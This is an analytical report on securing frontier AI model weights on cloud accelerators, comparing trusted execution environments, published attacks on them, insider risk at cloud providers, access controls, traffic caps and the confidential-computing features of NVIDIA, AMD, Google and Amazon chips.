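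Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend a TEE on the host to an accelerator without native protection.

In one approach, the hardware lets only the trusted execution environment (TEE) access the accelerator. For example, the server can reserve certain processor cores for the TEE and let only those cores run code that uses the accelerator. The server can also set up one-way areas of memory, so that the TEE writes the weights and prompts where only the accelerator can read them, and the accelerator writes its answers where only the TEE can read them. The TEE can stay small because the rest of the server's software remains outside it.

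The other way is to treat the entire virtual machine as the TEE. The accelerator is attached to that machine, so it is inside the boundary without special arrangement. This is simpler, but the trusted computing base is larger, as is usual with confidential virtual machines.

A lab on AWS would have to take the whole-machine approach, because enclaves cannot use accelerators. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, the hypervisor sets up a direct connection between an instance and its accelerator. The lab therefore depends on the hypervisor to connect each device to the right customer and keep everyone else out.

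In both approaches the weights reach the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a bridged system secure only if the accelerator encrypts its memory, isolates the programs running on it and has its debugging and monitoring functions turned off. If the TEE fails to enable these protections, the weights could leak from the chip even if the host is secure. Some accelerators may lack these protections altogether, and bridging on those chips does not meet the paper's standard.

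In 2024, one of AWS's three stated goals for securing AI was to encrypt all externally accessible links between devices. It then planned to encrypt data delivered to NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and its own Trainium2, which suggests that it did not think restricting operator access was enough on its own.

### Following the weights to an unprotected chip

Suppose a lab has encrypted a finished model and put it in an AWS storage bucket. It wants to run the model on an instance whose accelerators have no native protection. The instance starts from an attested image, and AWS's own KMS holds the key.

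| Where the weights are | Readable there? | Who might read them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | No | Only someone who can also get the key, such as an administrator who can edit the KMS policy |
| Network and Nitro Cards, on the way to the instance | No | The same people |
| The instance's main memory, after decryption | Yes | The lab's program and operating system; an intruder who controls either; the hypervisor, if it is faulty or malicious |
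| The link from the host to the accelerator | Yes | Someone with a probe on the link; possibly another device in the server, if the access rules fail |
| The accelerator's memory and cores | Yes | The accelerator's firmware; anyone who can use its debugging functions; someone with the right instruments and physical access |

The instance receives the encrypted weights from the bucket, presents its attestation document to obtain the data key, and decrypts the weights in main memory. The weights then remain readable somewhere on the server until the instance stops. The lab also relies on AWS to clear the accelerator's memory before another customer uses it.

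Sources disagree about how well the key is protected in the first two rows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think a provider that runs the KMS "essentially has access to it" and could bypass the policy. AWS claims that its KMS prevents staff from accessing customers' keys, and since 2022 it has let customers keep their keys outside its cloud. Moving the key elsewhere reduces the risk to the weights in the storage bucket but doesn't protect them in the last three rows, where they are already decrypted.

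Natively protected accelerators should prevent the hypervisor from reading the weights at any of these points, and the link would carry only encrypted data. This protection is meant to hold even when the hypervisor is hostile, whereas platform isolation depends on the hypervisor being sound.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. An intruder who takes over the program that serves the model can read the weights under either arrangement. Someone with a probe can attack the unprotected chip more easily because the link is unencrypted, although NVIDIA does not promise to stop physical attacks either. *Nitro System security in context* states that AWS strictly controls entry to its data centres, a claim that Redford and Kuan did not examine. The difference is greatest against an attacker who controls the provider's hypervisor or firmware, because that attacker might reach the weights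 on an unprotected chip without entering the building.

### Trusting the provider and trusting the chip maker

The main objection to platform isolation is that the customer must still trust the provider. AWS designs the cards, writes the hypervisor, signs the attestation documents and runs the building. In the example above, it also operates the KMS. An attacker who gained control of how AWS approves and signs its software could both break the isolation and produce false evidence that it is working. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list both effects among the possible results of a hypervisor flaw. Experts disagree about how likely such an attack is from inside a cloud company.

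Defenders of platform isolation can reply that requiring TEEs only replaces trust in a cloud company with trust in a chip manufacturer, which the lab cannot inspect either. AWS might even be the safer choice. Redford and Kuan argue that AWS has no business reason to let employees see customers' data and good reasons to prevent it.

This reply is weaker for GPUs than it first appears. A lab that rents an NVIDIA GPU from AWS has to trust NVIDIA in any case, because the chip computes on unencrypted weights. Without native protection, the lab also has to trust AWS's hypervisor. Native protection removes that need without requiring the lab to trust another company, since it already depends on whoever made the host's processor. AWS could still attack the hardware physically, but it could no longer read the weights through its own software.

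The case for platform isolation is strongest on chips that the cloud provider designs itself, and weakest on GPUs that could use native protection but have it turned off. Amazon designs Trainium and runs the servers that contain it, and Google does the same with its TPUs. Native protection on such a chip would still help against a rogue technician or a compromised hypervisor. It would help much less if the company itself were hostile, or if a government compelled it to cooperate, because the company that built the protection would be the one attacking it.

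### What evidence would show the two to be equivalent

Before substituting platform isolation for native protection, a lab needs evidence that the isolation stops the same attackers. The most important here are an insider with an operator's tools and an intruder who has taken over the host's software.

The most direct evidence would come from attacking a working system. AWS could give outside testers an operator's credentials and ask them to recover a dummy model from a running accelerator, first on a bridged chip and then on a natively protected one. The NCC review included no such test. Redford and Kuan report that AWS's monitoring of administrative commands works well in internal attack exercises, but detecting an intruder is different from preventing access to the weights, and AWS ran those exercises itself.

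A lab would also need to know exactly which hypervisor and firmware versions a host is running, and a signature that only identifies the machine as a Nitro host does not provide this. If the attestation document listed the versions and AWS published reference values for them, the lab could refuse to release weights to a host with a known flaw.

AWS has gone furthest in proving that its isolation software is correct. In 2026 it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory, processor state and devices. According to AWS, the rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through the engine. AWS used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Wilson puts the machine-checked proof at 330,000 lines. It shows that the engine is free of certain programming errors, isolates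 virtual machines correctly and prevents unauthorised information flow between them. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS will also let customers review the code and the proofs.

This proof is better evidence than the NCC review because it concerns the software itself, and better than many chip makers provide for their firmware. But AWS introduced the engine on servers with its Graviton5 processor, in instances meant for work such as databases and web applications. The proof would support the claim about model weights only if AWS used the engine on hosts with accelerators and the proof covered the ways an accelerator can read and write the host's memory. A lab would also need attestation to confirm that the host is running the version AWS proved correct.

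The lab would still need evidence that debugging is off on the accelerator, that no other program can read the accelerator's memory, and that nobody can tap its link to the host. AWS could supply some of this evidence by adding measurements of the accelerator's firmware and settings to the instance's attestation document. It would also have to encrypt the traffic on the link or show that an attacker could not reach the link.

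## The case against making hardware enclaves the main defence

Attested accelerators and platform isolation both place the main defence inside the server, but sceptics would place it elsewhere. Researchers keep breaking hardware enclaves, in one case with a device that cost less than $50. An employee who can change the key policy, or an intruder who finds a bug in the approved program, can also take the weights without breaking the enclave. Gloria Z (2026) makes a similar point in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post largely favourable to TEEs, noting that a program that sends its data to another server destroys confidentiality even if nobody breaks the encryption.

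Sceptics generally accept the use of enclaves, but they want labs to assume that an enclave will fail at some point and to spend first on defences that would still work when it does.

### Attacks through the memory bus

In the autumn of 2025 researchers published three attacks on the wiring between a server's processor and its main memory. All three require someone to install an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The WireTap team then extended its work to DDR5, a newer generation of memory, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues described the result in *TEE.fail*.

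The attacks targeted three protection schemes for server processors. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. The cost given below for WireTap comes from The Hacker News (2025), and the costs for the other two attacks come from the researchers' own statements, including an announcement by KU Leuven.

| Attack | Processors | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's response |
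|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon (SGX) | About $1,000 | Secrets from enclaves, including attestation keys | Intel: outside the threat model |
| Battering RAM | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon (SGX); AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory; on Intel, also attestation keys | Intel: outside the threat model, though newer Xeons have a mode that gives some protection; AMD: no fix planned |
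| TEE.fail | Intel 5th-generation Xeon (SGX and TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Both: outside the threat model; AMD: no fix planned |

These prices weaken a common defence of TEEs, that physical attacks need a laboratory and a large budget. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and simple tools, and think a hobbyist could do the same.

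All three attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against physical attacks, explains that the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text for as long as the key stays the same. An observer who cannot read the data can still see when it repeats, which can be enough to reveal a secret. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, the server version dropped this so that protected memory could grow from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. That change made enclaves big enough for work with frontier models, which would not fit in 512 megabytes, but it also made the enclaves easier to attack.

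The manufacturers have not promised a fix. Intel declined to register the first two attacks as vulnerabilities and took the same position on the third in a later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD refused fixes in two notices, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

In December 2025, AMD went beyond its threat model and fixed a different physical attack, on its security processor, as an extra precaution, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. That attack could be fixed in firmware, but firmware cannot change the circuits that encrypt memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update those circuits on existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic as of 2026.

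### Attacks that need only software

Better guards would not stop every attack, because some do not require physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde broke SEV-SNP with an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, as a cloud company normally does. That was enough to read and alter the memory of a confidential virtual machine and to forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time.

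AMD treated this attack as a vulnerability because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile host. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the fixes. The one for its EPYC 9005 server processors dates from November 2025, about five months before the researchers published. Customers who updated promptly were therefore protected before the details came out, though somebody else could have found the flaw earlier. The same group at ETH Zurich has since published another software attack on SEV-SNP in *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde).

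Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report a flaw that is harder to repair. AMD derives each chip's attestation keys from a secret stored in the chip, with a different key for each firmware version, so a machine with old, vulnerable firmware should be unable to pass for an up-to-date one. Shen and Qin extracted this secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. Anyone who has the secret can sign a valid report for any firmware version, so a verifier that requires the latest firmware can't be sure that one of these chips is running it.

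AMD told the two researchers it saw no need to act, because their attack depends on an earlier flaw it had already disclosed. But that flaw is in read-only code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and an attacker who controls the host can reinstall the old firmware that exposes it. A lab would do better to leave Milan off its list of approved processors.

Shen and Qin list at least ten named attacks on AMD's scheme, but this does not show Intel's is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel too, but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD because it had published more documentation and code. None of these papers tested Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The lack of published attacks on those chips may only mean that few outsiders have been able to examine them.

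### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a breached server

If an intruder breaks into one server, the lab can disconnect it, investigate and replace it. A stolen attestation key is harder to contain, because the thief can use it on other machines.

The key management service (KMS) cannot inspect the server requesting the weights and can only check a signed document. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a document that lists all the approved measurements and send it from a computer with no protection. The document passes the KMS's checks because the signature is valid and the measurements match the reference values. Chuang and colleagues took keys from Intel machines that Intel's attestation status rated as fully up to date, and could use them to sign false SGX or TDX reports on any processor.

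An attacker could buy a suitable server that has never held the weights and work for months to extract its attestation key, away from the lab's guards and logs. The same key might also unlock the lab's next model. Once the lab learns of the theft, it can reject the key's certificate, which is a routine task if somebody is assigned to it. Until then, the attacker's fake machine looks like any other approved machine in the records.

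To decrypt the weights, a thief with a stolen attestation key also needs a copy of the encrypted weights and permission to send requests to the KMS. Some of the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke were blockchain networks, where anyone with a passing attestation may join, and a lab should be much stricter about who can connect. But attestation is supposed to protect the weights from people who already have that access, such as an intruder with an engineer's credentials. If such an intruder also had a stolen attestation key, the lab would have lost its main protection against them.

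The obvious remedy is an allow-list, with the KMS releasing the key only to individual processors that the lab knows are in a secure building and rejecting all others, even those with genuine signatures. Chuang and colleagues recommend this, and report that several blockchain projects were adopting it or checking machines' locations. Intel advises customers to find out who physically controls a machine, and says owners can help by identifying which certificates belong to their hardware. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines.

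An allow-list should work well against a server that an attacker bought second-hand, because the attacker would have to steal the key from a listed machine inside a guarded building. Sceptics can fairly object that the hardware check then depends on guards and on the honesty of whoever runs the building, which is the kind of trust attestation was meant to replace.

### Limits of GPU protection

The memory-bus attacks target the host's processor, whereas a running model's weights are mostly in GPU memory. This separation gives limited protection, because NVIDIA's confidential computing works together with a TEE on the host, and the GPU's attestation does not automatically show which computer the GPU is in. Chuang and colleagues passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run GPU workloads without TEE protection and pass NVIDIA's check.

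Another weakness is that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, protect their memory with access controls but do not encrypt it. The hypervisor's requests to read the memory should fail, but a probe that reached it could read the weights unencrypted. Reaching it would be difficult because the memory is in the same package as the processor, so there is no socket for an interposer. None of the attacks described above reached it.

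The published attacks have mostly recovered keys rather than models. A possible exception is HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that Unmitigated Risk, a personal security blog, describes as extracting model weights. The evidence is thin, since it is a single line in a timeline that also says TEE.fail extracted AMD's attestation keys, which the TEE.fail researchers do not claim in their poster. An attack that recovers only keys can still put a lab's weights at risk, because in many designs the key that decrypts them passes through the host.

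### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

Physical attacks matter most if the attacker works for the company that owns the building. There has been a public dispute over whether the security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers such people. The policy sets out the protections Anthropic promises for its more capable models.

The critic in this exchange imagined a senior Amazon executive who wants a copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, and could have someone modify a server that runs it and copy the weights from memory. The critic had never talked to a security specialist who thought an ordinary cloud data centre could withstand this, and argued that Anthropic's own white paper on confidential inference lists protections that Anthropic's providers lack. The critic complained that Anthropic had promised to withstand such attackers and was not doing so,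 but did not object to the level of security itself.

A defender of Anthropic replied that the critic had shown only that the lab has to trust its providers to some extent, as most companies that rent computers do. Such companies reduce the risk with compensating controls, which are other technical and organisational safeguards. If Anthropic had seriously checked how Amazon guards against its own insiders, the remaining danger might be small. The defender also understood that Claude's weights ran in a locked-down TEE, with keys released only as needed, inside data centres already designed to limit insider risk. The defender added that the same cloud companies handle top-secret data for the US government.

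The critic answered that the government's facilities are separate and that Claude runs in ordinary ones. The critic also cited conversations with one or two Anthropic employees, who did not seem to think the company was secure against senior insiders at a provider. This is weak evidence, because the employees were not up to date on the subject and would not commit to a view.

The 2025 attacks support the critic's claim that such a theft is technically possible. A cloud company can easily afford the $1,000 of equipment, and the chip makers say openly that they do not defend against such attacks. The defender's account of the TEE also fits poorly with Anthropic's 2025 plan to rely on its providers for part of this protection.

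The defender has a point, though, that such an attack may be unlikely. The executive would need technicians to open the right server without anyone noticing or reporting it, and exposure could ruin the company. The critic did not examine the safeguards that might catch such an attempt, and the defender did not document them. Whether Anthropic broke its promise also depends on whether the policy covers attacks by a provider's senior executive.

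### Fewer copies, guarded buildings and two-person access

Sceptics would start with the number of readable copies, because each one needs a server in a building where nobody can open the server's case unnoticed. A lab that keeps its most sensitive model in two buildings can afford to guard each one far better than if it used twenty.

Physical security complements patching. *TEE Anchor* notes that the memory-bus attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, so locked cages, cameras and escorts can prevent attacks that no firmware update will fix. These measures do nothing against software attacks such as FABRICKED, for which AMD has issued updates. In a rented data centre, however, the guards normally work for the provider. They may stop a rogue technician, but they are unlikely to stop their own management. A lab worried about the provider's management needs its own staff on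 site, or its own building.

Two-person access means nobody can enter the server room, change the key policy or approve new code alone. How much it helps depends on how many people are eligible. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10% chance of recruiting any given administrator, and the administrators decide independently.

| Administrators with access | Chance of recruiting at least one | Chance of recruiting at least two |
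|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |

Requiring two people makes the attack much less likely to succeed when there are four administrators, but when there are twenty, an attacker who can approach them all still has better than even odds. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because anyone approached might report it, and a persistent attacker would probably be caught before approaching all twenty. Even so, a lab should cut the number of people with access before it relies on a two-person rule.

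### Limits on outgoing traffic

A cap on outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights over the network, however the thief got in. The weights are far larger than the answers a model sends to its users. If a site's outgoing connection can carry only a little more than the answers need, copying the weights takes a long time, even for an intruder who has defeated every other control.

The time needed to send a stolen file is its size divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to send at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Thieves may not need the full file, however. If four bits per weight are enough, as RAND assumes, and the lab stores 16, they could send a file a quarter of the size.

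| Speed of the connection | 1 TB | 0.25 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Mbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |

A theft that starts on Friday evening at 100 Mbit/s finishes before staff return on Monday. Slowing the transfer to 1 Mbit/s gives the lab weeks to notice, but this only helps if someone checks the traffic.

The cap on outgoing data should apply to the whole site. If a hundred servers hold the same model and each may send 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who controls them all can take a different part from each and copy the whole model in 22 hours. The limit should ideally be physical, because an intruder may be able to change a software setting. Gloria Z points out that a network cable can carry only so much data, whatever happens to the security software. A lab could run the site's only outgoing connection through deliberately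 slow equipment.

Slow connections also limit the number of users. A token is roughly four characters of English, so 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second each, that serves about 600 people at once, before allowing for images, files or encryption overhead. This might be enough for a model that only the lab's own researchers use. A popular product would need 100 Mbit/s or more for every 60,000 simultaneous users, which would let a thief copy the weights within a day. Traffic caps therefore suit models that a lab keeps for internal use much better than models it sells to the public.

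A traffic cap does not stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building, which is another reason for guards and searches. It also fails if the thief already has the encrypted weights and needs only the key, which is small enough to fit under the cap. A lab that relies on a cap should therefore keep the encrypted copies behind it too, instead of storing them under lighter security.

### What enclaves still stop

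Defenders of enclaves can accept most of these points and still object to putting enclaves last. Attackers cannot install an interposer remotely. On a patched server with a sound TEE, an administrator or intruder who controls the host would still need an unknown flaw or physical access, and the skill to use it. That excludes most potential attackers, including nearly all of the provider's ordinary staff.

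The published software attacks weaken this reply but don't defeat it. FABRICKED required control of the start-up firmware, which an employee who can only log in to a host may well not have, and AMD fixed the flaw. Someone will probably find another, but an attacker would have to use it before the manufacturer and the lab had updated the machines. That is a much smaller opportunity than an unprotected server, which is exposed every day.

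The alternatives fail too, some of them against attackers whom enclaves stop. Guards do not see a remote intruder. A two-person rule for the server room does not prevent an administrator from reading memory over the network. A traffic cap slows that administrator down but leaves the weights readable. Sceptics have a stronger case when the attacker is a state or the provider's management, since either may have both the access and the time to carry out a physical attack.

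Much of this disagreement is about likelihoods that nobody has measured. A lab could measure some of them by widening the dummy-model test that would compare platform isolation with native protection. Outside testers would try to steal the dummy model from a working site, first with an intruder's access to one server, then with a provider administrator's credentials, and then with supervised physical access to the racks. They would repeat each attempt with the enclave on and off, and with the traffic cap on and off. If testers with administrator credentials succeed only when the enclave is off, the enclave deserves a large share of the budget. If they succeed either way, by changing the key policy or exploiting the approved program, the lab should spend first on fixing those weaknesses.

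The physical test should measure detection as well as success. The testers could install a harmless device the size of an interposer and record how long it takes to be found. If the guards don't know about the test and the device stays in place for a month, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics' view of ordinary data centres. The lab should also present its KMS with an attestation signed by a key from a test machine that is not on the allow-list. The KMS should refuse to release the decryption key, even though the signature is valid and the measurements are correct.

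## What protection each accelerator in the labs' fleets offers

Any rule about Anthropic's weights would have to cover four families of accelerator. The company's prospectus for a stock-market listing, which it made public on 26 October 2026, describes a fleet of Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from both NVIDIA and AMD. Anthropic spent years building the software that decides which work runs on which chip, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). AMD's GPUs are the newest of the four. Anthropic named only the other three families when it announced a deal with Google and Broadcom in April 2026, and its first large batch of AMD chips is due in 2027.

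Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the main contracts in the prospectus, which total about $800 billion and run as late as 2036. Grouping them by chip type gives a rough picture of the fleet Anthropic is buying.

| Chips | Suppliers | Value of the contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs | Google, Broadcom and other TPU providers | $401–426 billion | 51–53% |
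| NVIDIA GPUs | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | About $251 billion | 31–32% |
| Trainium and other chips in AWS | Amazon | At least $110 billion | 14% |
| AMD Instinct GPUs | AMD | Over $20 billion | About 3% |

These shares are approximate because the contracts mix guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates, and because Forlini gives a lower total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Even so, TPUs clearly account for the largest share of the spending. NVIDIA's GPUs, which have the best-documented protection, account for about a third.

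Those GPUs come from four companies, each with its own staff and host software. (For Microsoft's cloud, Tom's Hardware lists NVIDIA GPUs, not Microsoft's own Maia chips.) Anthropic has also started to lease data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, but Forlini reports that outside partners will manage them, so Anthropic will still have to guard against compute-provider insiders there.

OpenAI's fleet is becoming mixed too. The company is among the largest buyers of NVIDIA's GPUs, and it planned to deploy its first custom chip by the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI designed that chip, called Jalapeño, with Broadcom. Tamindir's *OpenAI rakibinin Kapısını Çaldı*, a Turkish summary of OpenAI's deals, reports a six-gigawatt agreement with AMD. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out*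 reports that OpenAI also plans to buy Google's TPUs, citing one unnamed person. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and the terms were not final.

A lab that designs its own chip could build in whatever isolation and attestation it wants. It would also depend less on an outside designer's signature, but it would still have to trust its design partner and the factory.

Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs and also rents out NVIDIA GPUs. Meta recently became a TPU customer, according to *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* in Tom's Hardware. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, belongs to SpaceX, which owns the NVIDIA GPUs that Anthropic rents. A lab may therefore run its weights on a competitor's machines, as Anthropic does with both Google and SpaceX.

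### What was on offer in 2026

Early in 2026, elsiejang1 surveyed the public documentation for the accelerators that American labs use and found native protection only on NVIDIA's. A Google representative had confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not support confidential computing. For Trainium, elsiejang1 found no public description of such a feature, so Amazon may have protections it has not described. A lab that rents Trainium could ask Amazon privately, but outsiders cannot tell from the public documentation.

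The survey is a little misleading in giving the lack of encrypted memory as the main shortcoming of TPUs and Trainium, because NVIDIA's H100 lacks it too. The H100 differed from them in having access control, an encrypted link to the host and its own attestation. A standard that required encrypted accelerator memory would exclude the H100 along with the TPUs.

The table gives the position in mid-November 2026. "Not supported" means the maker or its partner has indicated that the chip lacks the feature. "Not documented" means elsiejang1 found no public description of native protection on the chip. That finding is now most of a year old.

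| Accelerator | Its memory | Link to the host | Links between chips | Attestation | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Closed to the host, not encrypted | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Signed by the GPU | Confidential mode since July 2023 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Isolated, with help from a TEE on the host | Encrypted | Encrypted | Signed by the GPU | On sale; confidential mode depends on the cloud |
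| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Inside a protected domain the size of a rack | Inside the domain | Inside the domain, up to 72 GPUs | Presumably signed by the GPU, as before | Anthropic has capacity on order |
| AMD Instinct | No enclave on the GPU | Encrypted, if the provider enables it | Not documented | The GPU identifies itself to the host's TEE | Anthropic's MI450s due from 2027 |
| Google Ironwood, TPU 8t and 8i | Not supported | Not supported | Not documented | Not supported | Ironwood on general release; 8t and 8i "coming soon" |
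| Google TPU 8tx | "Hardware isolation"; no claim of encryption | Encrypted | Unclear; size of group unpublished | Checked by the host; details for customers unpublished | "Coming soon" |
| AWS Trainium | Not documented | AWS planned encryption for Trainium2 in 2024 | Not documented | Not documented for the chip; the Nitro host signs | In use |

### How NVIDIA's generations differ

A frontier model does not fit on one chip. Google's TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two terabytes of weights would need at least ten of them for the weights alone. During inference the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and software may also send weights over the same links when it loads a model or moves parts of it. A lab therefore needs to know how many chips fit inside one protected group and what happens to data that leaves the group.

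Hopper protects each GPU and its link to the host, but traffic between GPUs stays unencrypted. Elsiejang1 lists some smaller leaks: certain control messages between the host and the GPU remain readable, and the timing of memory transfers could reveal information. These leaks look more useful for learning what a model is doing than for copying it. A more serious limit for a lab is that Hopper doesn't support confidential computing for large training jobs.

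Blackwell, which NVIDIA announced in March 2024, encrypts the traffic between GPUs that work on the same model. It also begins to make confidential training practical. That matters because labs use most of their computing for work other than serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Chips that protect only inference would leave most of that work unprotected.

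Vera Rubin extends the protected group to a whole rack. The NVL72 version combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, NVIDIA's own host processors. Tom's Hardware describes the rack and its internal connections as one security domain, so a model that fits in the rack could run without crossing an unprotected link. Data sent to another rack would leave the domain, and the lab would have to encrypt it some other way.

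With Vera Rubin, a lab also no longer needs a host processor from Intel or AMD. The lab has one fewer manufacturer to trust, and the published attacks on Intel and AMD processors do not directly apply. But NVIDIA then makes every part of the protection, so one mistake in its design could undermine both the host and the GPUs.

Anthropic has a contract with the cloud company Nscale for up to $44.6 billion of NVL72 capacity. Google Cloud said in April 2026 that it would offer Vera Rubin machines too. These racks look like the best place to keep restricted weights in Anthropic's future fleet, provided the suppliers run them in confidential mode.

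### AMD's route through the host processor

Protection for an AMD accelerator starts with AMD's server processors. SEV-SNP protects the host's memory, and an extension called SEV-TIO lets a device join the same trust boundary.

The accelerator must first show the confidential virtual machine its identity and security settings. If the virtual machine accepts them, the processor and the accelerator set up an encrypted channel over PCIe, the standard connection between a host and its devices. The protocol for this is called TDISP. The accelerator can then read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, which an ordinary device cannot do.

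This is better than simple bridging, in which the weights cross the link unencrypted. Someone probing the PCIe connection would see only encrypted data, and a host that swapped in a different device should fail the identity check. However, the channel protects the weights only until they reach the GPU. Elsiejang1 notes that an AMD Instinct GPU has no enclave of its own. Once the weights are in its memory, their safety depends on the ordinary design of the GPU and its firmware.

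The other weakness is that the weights' protection depends on the host's TEE. An attacker who breaks SEV-SNP can read the weights in the host's memory before they enter the channel. The attacks on AMD's server processors therefore also threaten weights sent to any AMD GPU that relies on those processors.

In practice, the gap between AMD and NVIDIA is narrower than "bridged" and "native" suggest, because Hopper and Blackwell also work with a TEE on the host. An attacker who breaks that TEE may get the weights on an NVIDIA machine too. Unlike AMD's GPUs, NVIDIA's block outside access to their own memory and sign their own evidence, so a key management service (KMS) can check the GPU as well as the host before it releases a key, and an administrator who later takes over the host still cannot simply read the GPU's memory.

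Elsiejang1's account predates Anthropic's first MI450s. Before putting restricted weights on them, Anthropic would need to find out from AMD whether the new GPUs isolate their own memory and can attest to a KMS directly.

### Google's TPU 8tx

On 9 November 2026 Google announced TPU 8tx, its first TPU system for confidential computing. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) repeats Google's central claim that the hardware isolates data and model weights even while they are in use. Google said that outside organisations had been asking for features such as specialised encryption. A year earlier, the Google representative at the workshop had told elsiejang1 that more demand might put confidential computing on the TPU roadmap.

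The announcement weakens but doesn't yet overturn the survey's finding that only NVIDIA offers native protection. AMD, which supplies the host processors, gives the fullest technical description. It says that prompts, weights and intermediate data are encrypted in the processor's memory and in transit between the host and the accelerators. AMD promises only "hardware isolation" while the TPU is computing.

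That wording leaves open whether the TPU encrypts its own memory. The protection may therefore resemble Hopper's, which keeps out the host's software but not a probe that reaches the memory.

AMD's description refers to data in transit "among the host and accelerators", which could include traffic between TPUs or only traffic to and from the host. Tom's Hardware also found no published figure for how many chips a system can contain. These are large gaps for a model spread over ten or more chips.

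#### Who checks the TPU

Attestation is the biggest open question about TPU 8tx. According to AMD, the host system verifies each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it access to protected memory. This closely resembles AMD's method for its own GPUs. The lab also needs to know whether its own KMS can check the TPU, and Tom's Hardware reports that Google has not published those details.

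If only the host can check the TPU, the KMS receives a signed statement about the host, and the only evidence that the TPU was checked properly is that the host runs approved software. Anyone who could forge the host's attestation could therefore also claim a TPU that doesn't exist. If the TPU signs its own statement, the attacker would also need to compromise a second key, from a different manufacturer.

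The TPU 8tx's host is AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processor. TEE.fail and FABRICKED both broke SEV-SNP on that generation, and AMD has fixed only the flaw behind FABRICKED. AMD's announcement mentions only SEV, the name for the whole family of features, and doesn't specify whether TPU 8tx uses SEV-SNP. A lab should find out before relying on the system.

The physical attacks matter more because some of these machines will be outside Google's buildings. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that selected customers will be able to install TPU 8tx in their own data centres. According to the article, Google's Mark Lohmeyer argues that the technology reduces the risk from people who physically operate someone else's facility. That is plausible for an operator who uses administrative software, but much less convincing for a technician who can open the case, because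 AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus from what it promises to stop.

#### The same chip with a different host

TPU 8tx uses the same chip as TPU 8t, with a different host processor and a different network between chips. TPU 8t and 8i use Axion, Google's own Arm processor, as their host processor, and TechRadar found no Axion machines on Google's list of supported confidential virtual machines. According to Google's documentation, customers also could not attach a TPU to any confidential virtual machine.

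One explanation, which Google has not confirmed, is that the TPU 8t chip already contained the isolation features and Google needed a host that could use them. Ironwood, the previous generation, had a hardware root of trust, secure start-up and restrictions on its test and debugging functions. If this explanation is right, making an ordinary TPU 8t confidential would probably require replacing the host, not just updating software. Anthropic's long TPU contracts could then supply it with many chips that never qualify under a strict rule.

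Google may be able to protect its own models sooner than its customers can protect theirs. According to Tom's Hardware, it already runs a service called Private AI Compute on what it calls a "hardened TPU platform" with protections "comparable to a typical TEE". Although that comparison is Google's own, the service suggests that "TPUs don't support confidential computing" described what customers could rent, and that Google had more protection in place internally.

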